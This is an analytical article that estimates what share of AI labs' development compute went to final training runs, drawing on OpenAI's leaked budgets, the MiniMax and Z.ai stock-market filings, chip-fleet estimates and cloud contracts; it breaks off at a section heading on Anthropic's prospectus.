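The documents date from September 2024, so their figures for the last quarter were forecasts. OpenAI's revenue for the year matched its forecast of $3.7 billion, but its compute forecast may have been less accurate. The possible error is limited because only one quarter was forecast. If OpenAI planned to spend a quarter of the $5 billion in those three months and actually spent 50% more or less, the final-run share would be between 9% and 11%.

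Matching a calendar year of spending to models released a quarter later is a rule of thumb. GPT-4o came out in May 2024, and OpenAI may have paid for some of its training in 2023. The full version of o3 came out in April 2025, too late for the list, though OpenAI may have paid for part of its training in 2024. Removing GPT-4o from the total reduces the share to 9%, and adding another run the size of GPT-4o's raises it to 11%. GPT-4.5, the run that matters most, took place entirely within 2024 if Epoch AI's dates are right.

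The figures also leave out the compute Microsoft used to run OpenAI's models in its own products, such as Copilot, and for its Azure cloud customers. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that this inference might add around 25% to OpenAI's total compute, and 50% at most. Including it would make development a smaller share of the total but would not change how development compute divides between final training runs and other work.

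### Later leaks

In November 2025 the technology writer Ed Zitron published figures from other documents that conflict with the ones given to investors. *Here's How Much OpenAI Spends On Inference and Its Revenue Share* reports that OpenAI spent $3.77 billion on inference at Azure in 2024, about twice the $1.8 billion in Epoch AI's breakdown. Other reports don't resolve the conflict. TheWrap's *Four Truths About OpenAI's Wild Financial Position* gives $2 billion, also from the investor documents, while the mid-2024 reports mentioned above put inference at around $4 billion.

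Zitron's documents did not include spending on training. If they are accurate about inference and the investor documents are accurate about training and research, OpenAI spent more on compute than Epoch AI thought, and the final-run share stays at 10%. If instead the total of $6.8 billion was right but more of it went to inference, development compute would be about $3 billion and the final-run share about 16%.

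Zitron obtained OpenAI's audited accounts in June 2026, and the Financial Times verified them. *OpenAI Losses Increased Nearly 8X in 2025, With Spending Hitting $34 Billion* reports that research and development cost $7.81 billion in 2024. That includes salaries and other expenses as well as compute, so $5 billion of compute would leave $2.8 billion for the rest. Amortisation over four years would imply $7 billion of compute and leave only $0.8 billion, which seems too little for OpenAI's researchers and data. The comparison is weaker if the audited accounts also spread the cost of research compute over several years, since they would then show less than OpenAI spent.

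### Compute budgets for 2025 and 2026

Media reports put OpenAI's spending on cloud compute at $16 billion in 2025. *Can AI companies become profitable?* (Sevilla, Petrovic and Ho, 2026) estimated that $8.3 billion went to development and about $8.8 billion to inference. It also stated that development compute had grown about 2.3-fold from 2024, which implies about $3.6 billion that year. This conflicts with the earlier estimate of $5 billion for 2024, which would make the growth only 1.7-fold. If the $3.6 billion figure is correct, final runs took 14% of development compute in 2024.

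OpenAI's audited accounts suggest the estimate for 2025 was too low. Sevilla and colleagues put all research and development, including staff and data, at about $15 billion, while the accounts show $19.18 billion. OpenAI's research and development expenses with Microsoft alone were $10.59 billion, and the company also rented computing power from other cloud providers. Zitron thinks the $10.59 billion was most likely the cost of training models.

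Some of this spending may have been inference. The accounts show $6.05 billion of expenses with Microsoft for all of 2025 under cost of revenue, the line for serving customers. Yet Zitron's earlier documents show $8.67 billion of inference spending on Azure by the end of September. The two figures could both be correct if OpenAI counted some inference as research and development, for example when models generated training data or wrote code for its staff. The two sets of documents may also use different definitions of inference, or one may be wrong.

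OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, testified in court that the company expected to spend $50 billion on computing in 2026, compared with about $30 million in 2017 (Bloomberg Law, *OpenAI to Spend $50 Billion on Computing in 2026, Brockman Says*, 2026). The $50 billion is roughly three times the 2025 figure. A forecast from a few months earlier put model training at $32 billion in 2026 and around $65 billion in 2027 (The Decoder, *OpenAI adds $111 billion to its cash burn forecast*). If the $32 billion covers all development compute and is part of Brockman's $50 billion, development would account for 64% of the total in 2026, up from about half in 2025. The two figures come from different sources, so they may not be comparable.

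OpenAI's forecasts have also changed a lot. In investor documents from 2024, the company projected spending $10 billion on training and $5 billion on research in 2026, The Decoder reported that October. Its later forecast of $32 billion for training is more than double those two figures combined.

None of these figures separates final runs from other development compute. The 2024 projections had separate lines for training and research, but the reports on the newer forecasts give only one figure for training, and the audited accounts have a single line for research and development. A stock-market prospectus might contain more detail, but OpenAI filed its draft confidentially and, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, its chief executive has since said the company will not list in 2026. The 10% estimate for 2024 is therefore still the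 only one for OpenAI based on a reported budget.

### Why GPT-5 had a smaller training run

GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, probably used less training compute than GPT-4.5, although every earlier numbered GPT model had used more than the one before it. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) explains the drop by separating total development compute from final runs. In its account, OpenAI was spending more on development overall, about $9 billion in 2025 by projections at the time, but had found a better use for the money than a larger final run. Looking only at final runs could have made it seem that OpenAI was cutting back.

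Post-training was the better use of compute. Until about September 2024, most language models used around 100 times as much compute for pre-training as for post-training. Researchers then found ways to train models to reason, which made additional post-training much more effective. Epoch AI estimates that these methods let a developer cut pre-training compute roughly tenfold and get the same performance. In its illustration, a model that needed $200 million of pre-training and $2 million of post-training would now need $20 million of pre-training and the same $2 million of post-training. The estimate relies on limited data and varies between benchmarks.

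This explains how OpenAI could make a better model with less compute, but not why it didn't apply the new methods to a model as large as GPT-4.5 to get an even better one. OpenAI could have afforded another final run of that size, which at $390 million would have cost about 4% of the $9 billion. Epoch AI argues that the obstacle was the work needed beforehand. Reinforcement learning has to be tested at length, and each test takes more time and compute on a larger model because the model has to attempt the tasks many times. OpenAI also needed more high-quality tasks and data. Meanwhile, Anthropic's models were doing better at coding, and customers had been expecting GPT-5 since 2023. OpenAI therefore released a smaller model with as much post-training as it could manage in the time.

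The argument is plausible, but the evidence for the role of experiments is indirect, because Epoch AI has no record of which experiments OpenAI ran or wanted to run. A smaller model is also cheaper to serve, which could have been reason enough to build one. Epoch AI considers this but is unsure how much it mattered, since OpenAI could have trained a large model and then distilled it into a smaller one trained to imitate it.

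Epoch AI also concludes that developing GPT-5 probably took more compute in total than developing GPT-4.5, because OpenAI's development spending rose from about $5 billion to about $9 billion. The company's spending clearly grew, since even amortisation over four years instead of two would put 2024 at $7 billion. But the claim about GPT-5 is closer to a guess, because these budgets cover the whole company, which was also working on video and on later models. As Sevilla and colleagues point out, there is no clear way to assign a share to GPT-5. Earlier reasoning models such as o1 probably contributed to it, and some of the work on GPT-5 will have helped its successors.

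Epoch AI expected the fall in training compute to be temporary. Post-training could grow perhaps tenfold every four months while it was a tiny part of the cost of a run, but once it was a large part, tripling it would nearly triple the cost of the whole run. Epoch AI therefore predicted that GPT-6 would use more training compute than GPT-5 and probably more than GPT-4.5, though it thought a shortage of good data or training tasks could prevent this. It also warned that training compute was becoming harder to define, because a developer might use a large model to write training data for a smaller one, and it is unclear whether the large model's compute should count towards the smaller one's.

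## Early 2026: the stock-market filings of MiniMax and Z.ai

In January 2026 two Chinese AI developers, Z.ai and MiniMax, listed their shares in Hong Kong. Z.ai, also known as Zhipu AI, became the first developer of large language models to go public when trading began on 8 January, according to Yicai Global's *Zhipu AI Soars in Hong Kong Stock Market Debut*. Caixin Global's *MiniMax Kicks Off $540 Million Hong Kong IPO Amid AI Gold Rush* (2026) gave 9 January as MiniMax's first trading day. To list, both companies had to publish detailed accounts, which showed how much they spent on development compute. These filings covered money already spent and came with an accountants' report, whereas outsiders studying OpenAI had relied on leaked documents that mixed forecasts with an amortised charge.

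Denain and Wu used the filings to repeat Epoch AI's calculation for OpenAI. They estimated that final training runs took 22.6% of development compute spending at MiniMax and 12.3% at Z.ai, compared with about 10% at OpenAI in 2024. The filings made the figures for total development compute spending much more reliable, but neither company published the cost of its final runs, so Denain and Wu still had to estimate it.

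### The compute lines in the accounts

MiniMax, which makes language, video and speech models, reports "cloud services expenses related to training" under research and development expenses. This line covers "foundational model training, architectural experimentation, large-scale evaluation, and early-stage prototyping", so it combines final training runs and experiments. A separate line under cost of sales, "cloud services costs related to inference activities", covers the compute used to serve customers.

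| MiniMax, $ million | 2023 | 2024 | Jan–Sep 2024 | Jan–Sep 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud services for training | 47.2 | 140.6 | 103.1 | 142.4 |
| Cloud services for inference | 4.1 | 26.0 | 18.4 | 38.0 |
| Research and development staff | 18.7 | 40.4 | 28.5 | 28.5 |

In the first nine months of 2025, MiniMax spent five times as much on cloud services for training as on research staff, and 79% of its compute spending went to development. The company rents all the compute it uses for research and development, so its reported spending on cloud services for training should cover nearly all of that compute.

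The equivalent at Z.ai (Zhipu AI) is the "computing service fee" that it pays to outside suppliers. In its filing, the company includes some of these fees in cost of revenue, for the computing needed to provide its services, and others in research and development. CnTechPost's *Chinese AI star Zhipu sees wider loss on R&D spending* (2026) reports that the company attributed part of the growth in its 2025 research expenses to higher fees for "the iteration of foundational models".

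In its breakdown of company spending, Epoch AI puts Z.ai's compute spending in the first half of 2025 at $183 million for development and $9 million for serving. The serving figure is low partly because about 85% of Z.ai's revenue in that period came from installing models on customers' own infrastructure, where Z.ai does not pay for the chips that run them.

### How Denain and Wu estimated the final runs

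The accounts in the prospectuses stopped before the end of 2025, so Denain and Wu used the most recent twelve months available for each company. As with OpenAI, they allowed a one-quarter lag between spending and model releases.

| | MiniMax | Z.ai |
|---|---|---|
| Period of spending | October 2024 to September 2025 | July 2024 to June 2025 |
| Period of model releases | January to December 2025 | October 2024 to September 2025 |
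| Development compute, as stated | $141 million | $216 million |
| Final-run share | 22.6% | 12.3% |

For most models, they took the training FLOP from Epoch AI's database and converted it to dollars with the usual formula. They assumed that every run used Nvidia H800 chips. MiniMax-M2 was trained in a faster 8-bit format, so they assumed a higher peak rate for it, 1.513 × 10^15 FLOP per second. They used a range for any model whose developer had disclosed too little to determine its training FLOP.

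They combined the uncertainties in a Monte Carlo simulation, which repeats a calculation many times with randomly drawn inputs. Each of the 50,000 draws included a price per chip-hour, a utilisation rate and, where necessary, a model's FLOP count. They used the ends of their usual ranges for price ($1.50 to $3.00) and pre-training utilisation (15% to 35%) as the 10th and 90th percentiles.

Within each draw, Denain and Wu gave every model the same price and the same utilisation rate for a given kind of training, because they thought these mostly reflected market conditions at the time, which would affect all the runs. This makes the final intervals wider than if they had drawn values separately for each model, which would have let some errors cancel. With a shared price, an error raises or lowers the cost of every model at once.

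Price and pre-training utilisation are uncertain enough that the 90% interval for Z.ai's final-run share runs from roughly half to twice the median, or about 6% to 25%. MiniMax's interval is wider, perhaps 10% to 50%, because the FLOP count for one of its largest runs is also very uncertain. These are rough calculations from Denain and Wu's input ranges, but they show that the gap between MiniMax's 22.6% and Z.ai's 12.3% is small compared with the uncertainty in either figure.

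The conclusion that final runs took less than half of development compute is safer. At the medians, Z.ai's final runs would have to cost four times the estimate to reach half, and MiniMax's would have to cost 2.2 times the estimate, which is near the upper end of MiniMax's interval.

### Totals that do not match their periods

MiniMax's accounts imply a total of $179.9 million for the twelve months to September 2025. That is $37.5 million for the last quarter of 2024, found by subtracting the first nine months from the full year, plus $142.4 million for the first nine months of 2025. Denain and Wu state $141 million for the same twelve months, but that figure matches calendar 2024.

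If they also used $141 million to calculate the share, MiniMax's final runs cost about $32 million, and the correct share is about 18%. But their other figures suggest that they used the correct total, $179.9 million, and that only the stated amount is wrong, so the 22.6% share is probably right. They put the median cost of Hailuo 02, a video generator, at $18 million, or about 40% of MiniMax's final-run total. That $18 million is 44% of the $41 million implied by a 22.6% share of $179.9 million, but 56% of $32 million. Removing the Hailuo models also lowers the share by 10.4 percentage points. That equals $18.7 million if the total is $179.9 million, but only $14.7 million if it is $141 million, which is less than their estimate for Hailuo 02 alone.

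Z.ai's total may have a similar problem. If the company spent $216 million on development compute in the twelve months to June 2025, and $183 million of that in the last six, it spent only $33 million in the second half of 2024. Development compute would then have risen from 18% of research and development expenses in that half to 83% in the next, and nothing in the accounts suggests such a sudden change. The $216 million would be easier to explain as a figure for calendar 2024, because it would be 71% of that year's research and development expenses, close to MiniMax's 74% for the same year.

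A more plausible total for the right period is about $315 million, assuming compute made up 71% of research and development expenses in the second half of 2024. If Denain and Wu calculated Z.ai's 12.3% share from $216 million, correcting the total would reduce the share to about 8%. If they used the correct total, as they seem to have done for MiniMax, the share needs no correction.

### Video, reinforcement learning and owned hardware

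Hailuo 02 affects MiniMax's result more than any other model does. Denain and Wu give its cost a 90% interval of $5 million to $51 million. If the other models' costs are held at their median estimates, MiniMax's final-run share would be 15% at the low end of that interval and 41% at the high end.

They consider the $18 million median reasonable because Hailuo products brought in about a third of MiniMax's revenue in 2025, and companies tend to spend more on training the models that matter most to their business. Revenue is a weak check on training costs, however. Talkie and Xingye, the company's apps for chatting with AI characters, earned slightly more than Hailuo in the first nine months of 2025, but that does not show what their models cost to train. Hailuo's share of revenue was also only 7.7% in 2024.

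Without the Hailuo family, MiniMax's share falls to 12.2%, with a 90% interval of 6.4% to 23.5%. Denain and Wu treat this as a lower bound because they removed the final video runs from the numerator but left video research in the denominator. If video took a third of development compute, in line with its share of revenue, the share for the rest of the company would be about 18%.

The cost of reinforcement learning is also uncertain, because it is unclear from the article which of Denain and Wu's two utilisation ranges the simulation used. The midpoint is 10% for the main text's range and about 3% for the appendix's, so the same reinforcement learning would cost about three times as much under the appendix's assumptions. If Z.ai's share of 12.3% rests on the main text's range and reinforcement learning made up a tenth of the final-run cost, switching to the appendix's range would raise the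 share to 15%. If reinforcement learning made up 30% of the cost, the share would rise to about 20%.

Z.ai's total also leaves out some compute. The company owns and leases some servers, but its prospectus does not give the cost of using them for research, so Denain and Wu counted only its fees to outside suppliers. They think those fees paid for most of its development compute. Including the servers would increase the total without changing the estimated cost of the final runs, so the final runs' true share is probably lower. If the servers added 10% to the total, for example, a share of 12.3% would fall to 11.2%.

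Denain and Wu also left out models the companies sold to customers but did not release publicly. They expect the omission to matter little, because these were probably released models with a small amount of extra training.

### Do followers need fewer experiments?

A company behind the frontier (a follower) can avoid many failed experiments by reading the leading labs' papers, hearing rumours, studying their models' behaviour or training on those models' outputs. Even knowing that something is possible helps, because the follower can concentrate on reproducing it. Denain and Wu therefore reason that followers should need fewer experiments and spend a larger share of their development compute on final runs (the catch-up hypothesis).

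MiniMax's higher share fits the hypothesis. There is also evidence that the company learned from a frontier lab, since Anthropic has accused it of collecting over 13 million exchanges with Claude to train its own models. But Z.ai was also behind the frontier, and its share was close to OpenAI's. Its GLM-5 model often identifies itself as Claude, which could mean that Z.ai trained on Claude's answers too. Denain and Wu give this evidence little weight, because the model could have learned to do so from AI-generated text on the web.

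The evidence from MiniMax is weaker than it first appears, because its higher share depends heavily on a video model. Exchanges with Claude could have let MiniMax skip experiments on language models, but would have helped much less with learning to generate video. Without the Hailuo video models, MiniMax's share looks similar to the other two companies' shares, unless video research also took a large part of the total.

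Copying can also make final runs cheaper. Epoch AI estimates that training on a stronger model's outputs might let a company reach similar capabilities with several times less compute. If a follower halves its spending on both experiments and final runs, its total spending halves but the final-run share stays the same. A follower might also spend the savings on its own new experiments. The share is therefore a poor test of whether followers benefit from frontier labs' work.

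Epoch AI used the filings again in *Keeping up with the GPTs*, its April 2026 article on whether companies with much less compute can compete with frontier labs. It estimates that Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute in 2025 as MiniMax and Z.ai combined. Because both Chinese companies still spent much more on compute outside final training runs than on the runs themselves, Epoch AI concludes that copying had not removed the need for experiments. It adds that a follower needs time, perhaps three months, to train its own model after learning how a rival's works, and that frontier labs can also copy ideas from smaller companies.

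The filings support the claim that copying had not eliminated the cost of experiments, as long as experiments made up a good part of the spending outside final runs. They don't show how much copying reduced that cost, because nobody knows what MiniMax and Z.ai would have spent without other companies' work to learn from. By Denain and Wu's figures, MiniMax spent about $140 million outside final runs and Z.ai about $190 million, each less than 5% of the $4.5 billion OpenAI spent outside final runs in 2024. Yet Z.ai's prospectus cites a July 2025 ranking that placed its GLM-4.5 model third in the world across twelve benchmarks. The company's industry consultant produced the ranking, and benchmarks can overstate the abilities of models trained on other models' outputs. Even so, a follower may save a great deal of money while dividing its compute much as the leader does.

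### Comparing three companies

Denain and Wu argue that OpenAI's small final-run share in 2024 was not a fluke, because MiniMax and Z.ai show the same pattern despite the three companies' very different budgets and business models and their locations in two countries. That is reasonable for the broad pattern, since all three central estimates of the share are well below half and two of the three development totals come from published accounts. But they used similar assumptions about chips and prices for all three companies, so a mistake in them could shift every estimate in the same direction.

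Three companies are too few to show why the shares differ. MiniMax makes language, video and speech models. Z.ai makes image and video generators, coding models and agents. Each kind of model needs its own experiments. The timing of a single large run can also change a company's share in a given year. As with OpenAI, the estimates cover all development compute other than final training runs, not just experiments.

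Because Denain and Wu have only one year of data for each company, they also can't show whether the shares are stable. Both companies have since spent more on research and development. Caixin Global's *MiniMax's Revenue Jumps 280% as Business Customers Drive Growth* (2026) reports that MiniMax's spending rose 139% to $297 million in the first half of 2026. Z.ai's rose 34% to 2.13 billion yuan, or about $296 million at the exchange rate that Denain and Wu used, according to Zhipu AI's *Interim Results Announcement for the Six Months Ended June 30, 2026* (2026). These totals include salaries, so a second estimate of the shares would need each company's compute expenses and the training FLOP of its newer models.

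## 2025 and 2026: estimates from cloud contracts, chip counts and power

By the summer of 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta had published no compute accounts like those of MiniMax and Z.ai. Outsiders had to estimate these labs' compute from their payments to cloud providers, the power capacity of their data centres, and the number of chips their parent companies had bought. This evidence gives an estimate of total compute, the first term in the subtraction method, but doesn't show how much of that total served customers or went to final training runs.

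### Converting money, power and chip sales

Dividing what a lab pays by the price of a chip-hour gives the number of chip-hours it bought. In Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026), the institute's analysts use this method to estimate Anthropic's fleet at the end of 2024. Press reports put the company's cloud spending at $2.5 billion in 2024 and $6.8 billion in 2025. The analysts fitted a growth curve to the two totals and found that Anthropic was spending at a rate of about $3.58 billion a year when 2024 ended. They assumed a price of $1.95 for an hour of one H100-equivalent, slightly below the market rate, because Anthropic signs long contracts and uses cheaper chips designed by Google and Amazon:

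$3.58 billion / ($1.95 × 8,760 hours) ≈ 209,000 H100-equivalents

The 90% interval runs from 145,000 to 298,000.

This method can be far off if a lab pays an unusual price. Google agreed to rent 110,000 chips from SpaceX for $920 million a month from October 2026. Epoch AI presumes these are Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips, which would make them equal to about 280,000 H100s. Google would then be paying about $4.50 per H100-equivalent hour. An analyst who knew only the monthly payment and assumed a price of $2 an hour would infer 630,000 H100-equivalents, more than twice the number implied by Epoch AI's assumption.

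Estimating compute from power capacity avoids the problem of price, but the analyst has to know which chips use the power. OpenAI disclosed that its data centres had 0.2 gigawatts of capacity at the end of 2023, 0.6 at the end of 2024 and about 1.9 at the end of 2025. By Epoch AI's figures, an H100 needs about 1,450 watts, including its share of the server and other computing equipment. A GB200, one of the Blackwell chips, needs about 2,090 watts but has the computing capacity of 2.53 H100s. A fleet drawing 1.9 gigawatts would therefore have the computing capacity of 1.3 million H100s if it contained only H100s, and 2.3 million if it contained only GB200s.

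OpenAI doesn't disclose its mix of chips, so the analysts assumed that the chips it added each year matched what Nvidia had sold shortly before. They estimate from OpenAI's power capacity that it had 1.74 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, with a 90% interval of 1.25 million to 2.19 million. They allow a 10% chance that OpenAI's power figures include cooling and other building loads, which would leave less power for chips. As a check, they estimated the fleet from OpenAI's cloud spending and got 1.64 million. The two methods agree less well for the end of 2024, when the estimate was 506,000 H100-equivalents from spending and 384,000 from power.

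Estimates for a lab inside a large technology company start from the parent's chip purchases. Epoch AI estimates that by the end of 2025 Google owned Nvidia chips equal to 1.23 million H100s and its own TPU chips equal to another 3.73 million, about 5 million in total. New chips take time to install. CoreWeave, a cloud provider, at one point needed about three months, and overheating racks delayed many GB200s in early 2025. The analysts assumed a delay of half a quarter to two quarters. Because Google's fleet was growing so fast, this delay alone lowers the estimate of working chips to 69% of those it owned, or about 3.4 million H100-equivalents. The analysts then assigned 46% of the working chips to Google DeepMind, which gives 1.58 million.

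### The AI Chip Users explorer

Epoch AI published these estimates in September 2026 in its AI Chip Users explorer, which covers five American developers: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta Superintelligence Labs (Meta's frontier AI division) and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI).

| Developer | Main evidence for 2025 | End of 2024, H100-equivalents | End of 2025, H100-equivalents | 90% interval for 2025 |
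|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Its own power figures | 384,000 | 1.74 million | 1.25 to 2.19 million |
| Google DeepMind | Google's chips and a guess at the lab's share | 420,000 | 1.58 million | 1.01 to 2.55 million |
| Anthropic | A rival's estimate of its power capacity | 209,000 | 1.19 million | 0.84 to 1.72 million |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | Meta's chips and a guess at the lab's share | 248,000 | 1.00 million | 0.61 to 1.64 million |
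| SpaceXAI | Chips in two data centres | 203,000 | 0.64 million | 0.59 to 0.79 million |

SpaceXAI has the narrowest interval because company statements give the number of chips in its Colossus data centres near Memphis, and Epoch AI assumes that no other lab used them in 2025. At the end of that year, the two sites held the equivalent of about 554,000 H100s, and the lab probably rented more. The explorer's announcement gives a total of 615,000, while its documentation gives 635,000.

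The estimate for Anthropic has a weaker basis, a memo in which OpenAI told its investors that Anthropic had 1.4 gigawatts of capacity, about three quarters of OpenAI's. Yet Anthropic's reported cloud bill for 2025 was only 42% of OpenAI's. If its capacity had also been 42% of OpenAI's, it would have had about 730,000 H100-equivalents, below the interval's lower bound. Epoch AI suggests that Anthropic may have added much of its capacity late in the year, or paid less for it.

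The data centres support the higher figure. One Amazon campus in Indiana, built for Anthropic, held about 700,000 of Amazon's Trainium2 chips, equivalent to 470,000 H100s, and Anthropic rented many other chips elsewhere. But the nearly sixfold growth in the table is less certain than it looks, because the 2024 figure is based on spending and the 2025 figure on power.

The explorer counts research, training and inference together, and it includes chips that a lab could use, even if some of them sat idle. Epoch AI gives a split only for OpenAI, based on reported spending, about half of which went to development in 2025. The labs' totals also differ in what they include. Anthropic's covers the chips that run Claude for Amazon's and Google's cloud customers, because Anthropic pays for them, while OpenAI's probably leaves out the chips that Microsoft uses to run OpenAI's models.

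Comparing a fleet with a training run also requires converting the year-end chip count into the chip-hours available during the year. OpenAI's fleet more than quadrupled in 2025. If it grew at a steady rate, it averaged about 900,000 H100-equivalents and provided 7.9 billion chip-hours. Multiplying the December fleet by the hours in a year would give 15.3 billion, nearly twice as many. The lower figure is consistent with OpenAI's reported cloud bill of $16.3 billion, which would then work out to a plausible $2.07 per chip-hour. If half of the 7.9 billion chip-hours went to development, another run like GPT-4.5's, with 63,000 chips working for 122 days, would have used about 5% of the development hours.

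### Why contracts are a poor measure of use

Labs have announced cloud contracts worth far more than they currently spend on compute. Anthropic described many of its own in its stock-market prospectus, and Tom's Hardware collected the terms. Four of the largest show how much they vary:

| Supplier | Amount | Period | When Anthropic can leave |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broadcom, for Google's TPUs | About $161.2 billion in rent | Five-year leases, with some capacity from 2026 and more from 2027 | Only on default |
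| SpaceX | Up to $120.5 billion | Into 2029 | On 90 days' notice, after initial periods that end in January and March 2027 |
| Google | At least $114.5 billion | April 2026 to July 2033 | Only after a serious breach by Google |
| Amazon | At least $110 billion | May 2026 to April 2036 | Only after a serious breach by Amazon |

The amounts for Google and Amazon are minimums, while the amount for SpaceX is a ceiling, so their sum is neither what Anthropic must pay nor the most it could pay. Published totals have varied widely as a result. CNA's *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout* used a confidential version of the prospectus from September 2026. Forlini (2026), in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*, gave $542 billion to $567 billion from the public version a month later. Tom's Hardware added up the named deals and got $782 billion to $807 billion. IBTimes UK's *'Misanthropic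 and Evil'* reported that Anthropic disclosed a total of $900.9 billion in November, nearly all of it for computing and infrastructure.

The SpaceX deal shows that a contract's headline figure may be much larger than the amount anyone is committed to pay. Under the original terms, which Willison (2026) quotes from SpaceX's prospectus, Anthropic would pay $1.25 billion a month through May 2029, and either party could leave on 90 days' notice. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic to Pay SpaceX Nearly $45 Billion for Computing Deal* (2026) added up the payments for the full term. Barchart's *The 180-Day Lease Holding Up SpaceX's $2 Trillion IPO* reported that Musk later called the agreement "a 180-day lease with a mutual 90-day cancellation notice thereafter".

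The two companies later enlarged the deal, to about $3.1 billion a month once SpaceX delivers all the capacity, but kept the right to end it early. According to Infobae's *Anthropic pagará hasta USD 120.500 millones a SpaceX por cómputo* (2026), the contracts would end around late April and late June 2027 if either side gave notice as soon as it could. Even if Anthropic paid the full monthly rate from May 2026 through June 2027, it would spend about $43 billion, or 36% of the $120.5 billion ceiling.

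Minimum commitments can also mislead, because a lab may have to pay for compute it never uses. In the passage CNA quotes, Anthropic told investors, "If our actual spend falls short, we must pay Google the difference." About 80% of the $518 billion in that version of the prospectus was either impossible to cancel or payable regardless of use.

Labs also sign contracts well before they receive the compute. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) describes a deal in which lenders committed $34.5 billion to buy TPU systems for Anthropic to lease for five years. The lenders release the money in about 16 stages as the equipment arrives, and expect to have paid out around $24 billion by the summer of 2027. Meta's $14.2 billion contract with CoreWeave averages about $2.3 billion a year, but Epoch AI infers from CoreWeave's accounts that Meta was spending at most $800 million a year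 in early 2026.

The total value of a long contract is weak evidence of spending in any single year. The Amazon minimum averages $11 billion a year over ten years, but the payments need not be even. Tom's Hardware estimates that Anthropic's five largest deals would cost $103 billion a year once suppliers deliver everything, whereas the company's entire compute bill for the first half of 2026 was $8.9 billion. Some commitments also don't cover chips. Anthropic has started to lease chips and data-centre space under separate agreements. A normal cloud price covers both, so dividing the combined total by that price would give the wrong result if either part is missing or covers a different period.

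A chip's owner, renter and user can all be different companies, and the user can change. xAI built Colossus 1 to train its Grok models. SpaceX later acquired xAI and rented the site to Anthropic to "monetize unused compute capacity", according to SpaceX's prospectus, as quoted in The Deep Dive's *SpaceX S-1 Reveals Anthropic Is Paying $1.25 Billion a Month*. Google rents some of its TPUs to Anthropic and also rents Nvidia chips from SpaceX. An analyst who credits every chip to its owner's lab and then adds Anthropic's rented chips counts some of them twice.

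We also can't tell from a contract whether its chips will run experiments. The Deep Dive reports that Anthropic intended to use the SpaceX capacity mainly for its subscribers. But according to the prospectus, Anthropic runs its compute as "a single, shared resource across all workloads". A contract for serving customers can therefore increase experiment compute, because the new chips can take over requests from other chips and free those for experiments.

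### Chips that labs share with cloud, search and advertising

Google and Meta own most of their chips, so rental contracts cover less of their compute. Their AI labs also share the chips with other very large businesses, which makes the labs' own use hard to estimate. Google also uses its chips for search, advertising and translation, and rents some to cloud customers. Meta also uses its chips for the recommender systems that choose which posts and advertisements people see.

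Google's finance chief, Anat Ashkenazi, has said that around half of the company's machine-learning compute went to Google Cloud in 2025, and that "just over half" would do so in 2026. Epoch AI notes that she didn't say whether this was a share of power, money or processing capacity. The cloud half also includes some of DeepMind's serving compute, because businesses pay for its Gemini models through Google Cloud. Epoch AI's analysts assumed that DeepMind's work took about 35% of the cloud half and 57% of the rest:

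0.5 × 35% + 0.5 × 57% = 46%

Both percentages are mostly guesswork. Together they imply that DeepMind's share of Google's compute could be anywhere from about a third to two thirds. The research firm SemiAnalysis has estimated that DeepMind's training alone took roughly 40% of the total. If that is right and the cloud business took half, only 10% was left for search, advertising and the consumer Gemini app, which seems too little. At least one of the figures is probably wrong or measures something different.

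Epoch AI's analysts use Alphabet's reported spending as weak evidence of Google DeepMind's development compute. Alphabet, Google's parent, reported spending $16.76 billion in 2025 on "Alphabet-level activities", which it describes as mainly shared AI research and development. Epoch AI estimates that Google pays less than $1 per H100-equivalent hour because it designs its own chips and pays no cloud provider's profit. If half the spending went to compute, DeepMind would have had over a million H100-equivalents for research and development alone. The analysts think that may be too high, and the spending category also includes legal costs and philanthropy.

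Google's chip purchases may also become harder to interpret. IBTimes UK's *Investors Dump Alphabet Stock After Profit Miss* reports that sales of TPUs to outside customers contributed to the 103% rise in Google Cloud's revenue in the third quarter of 2026. Analysts have to subtract any TPUs Google sold before estimating how many DeepMind could use.

Meta has been even less specific. In early 2025 it said that most of its capital spending that year would go to its core business instead of generative AI. Most of its AI chips could still have gone to generative AI, because capital spending also covers things other than AI. In Epoch AI's example, 70% of capital spending goes to AI and 51% goes to the core business. If the 30% that isn't for AI all belongs to the core business, only 21% is left for recommender systems, which is 30% of the AI spending.

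Later that year Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, promised the lab "industry-leading levels of compute and by far the greatest compute per researcher". Compute per researcher could approximate experiment compute if it excludes large training runs and serving, but Meta didn't define the term or give a number. Outside analysts thought in mid-2025 that recommender systems used 50% to 60% of Meta's chips. Epoch AI estimates the lab's share at 33% to 80%, a range it calls rough. Meta probably had 1.72 million H100-equivalents running, so the lab's share would be 570,000 to 1.38 million.

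Even when a company states a cluster's purpose, outsiders may not know how it used all the chips. Meta said in 2024 that it would use 100,000 H100s to train frontier models, but the largest training run it disclosed in 2025 used 32,000 chips, for a model it never released. People outside Meta don't know what the other chips were used for.

### How the errors combine

Suppose an analyst estimates that a lab has 100 units of compute, give or take 20. Serving takes 45, give or take 15, and final training runs take 8, give or take 4. The remainder, non-final development compute, is 100 − 45 − 8 = 47. If the three errors are independent, they partly cancel, so the analyst squares them, adds the squares and takes the square root:

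√(20² + 15² + 4²) = √641 ≈ 25

The remainder is therefore 47, give or take about 25. Almost all of the uncertainty comes from the total and from serving. Knowing the total exactly would cut the margin of error to between 15 and 16, but knowing the exact cost of the final runs would barely reduce it.

The errors may not be independent. If the analyst estimated serving as 45% of the total, as one would for OpenAI, an overestimate of the total also inflates serving, and the two errors partly cancel when serving is subtracted from the total. With an error of 15 percentage points in the serving share, the combined error falls from 25 to about 19.

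The final-run share stays below half despite these errors. Final runs take 8 of the 55 units of development compute in this example, or about 15%. Even if they took 12 units and development compute were only 30, their share would be 40%.

An error of 20% in the total is optimistic for some labs. Epoch AI's interval for DeepMind extends from 36% below the central estimate to 61% above it. If the error in the total were 50 units and the other errors were unchanged, the remainder would be 47 give or take 52, a range that includes zero.

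## Late 2026: what Anthropic's prospectus shows

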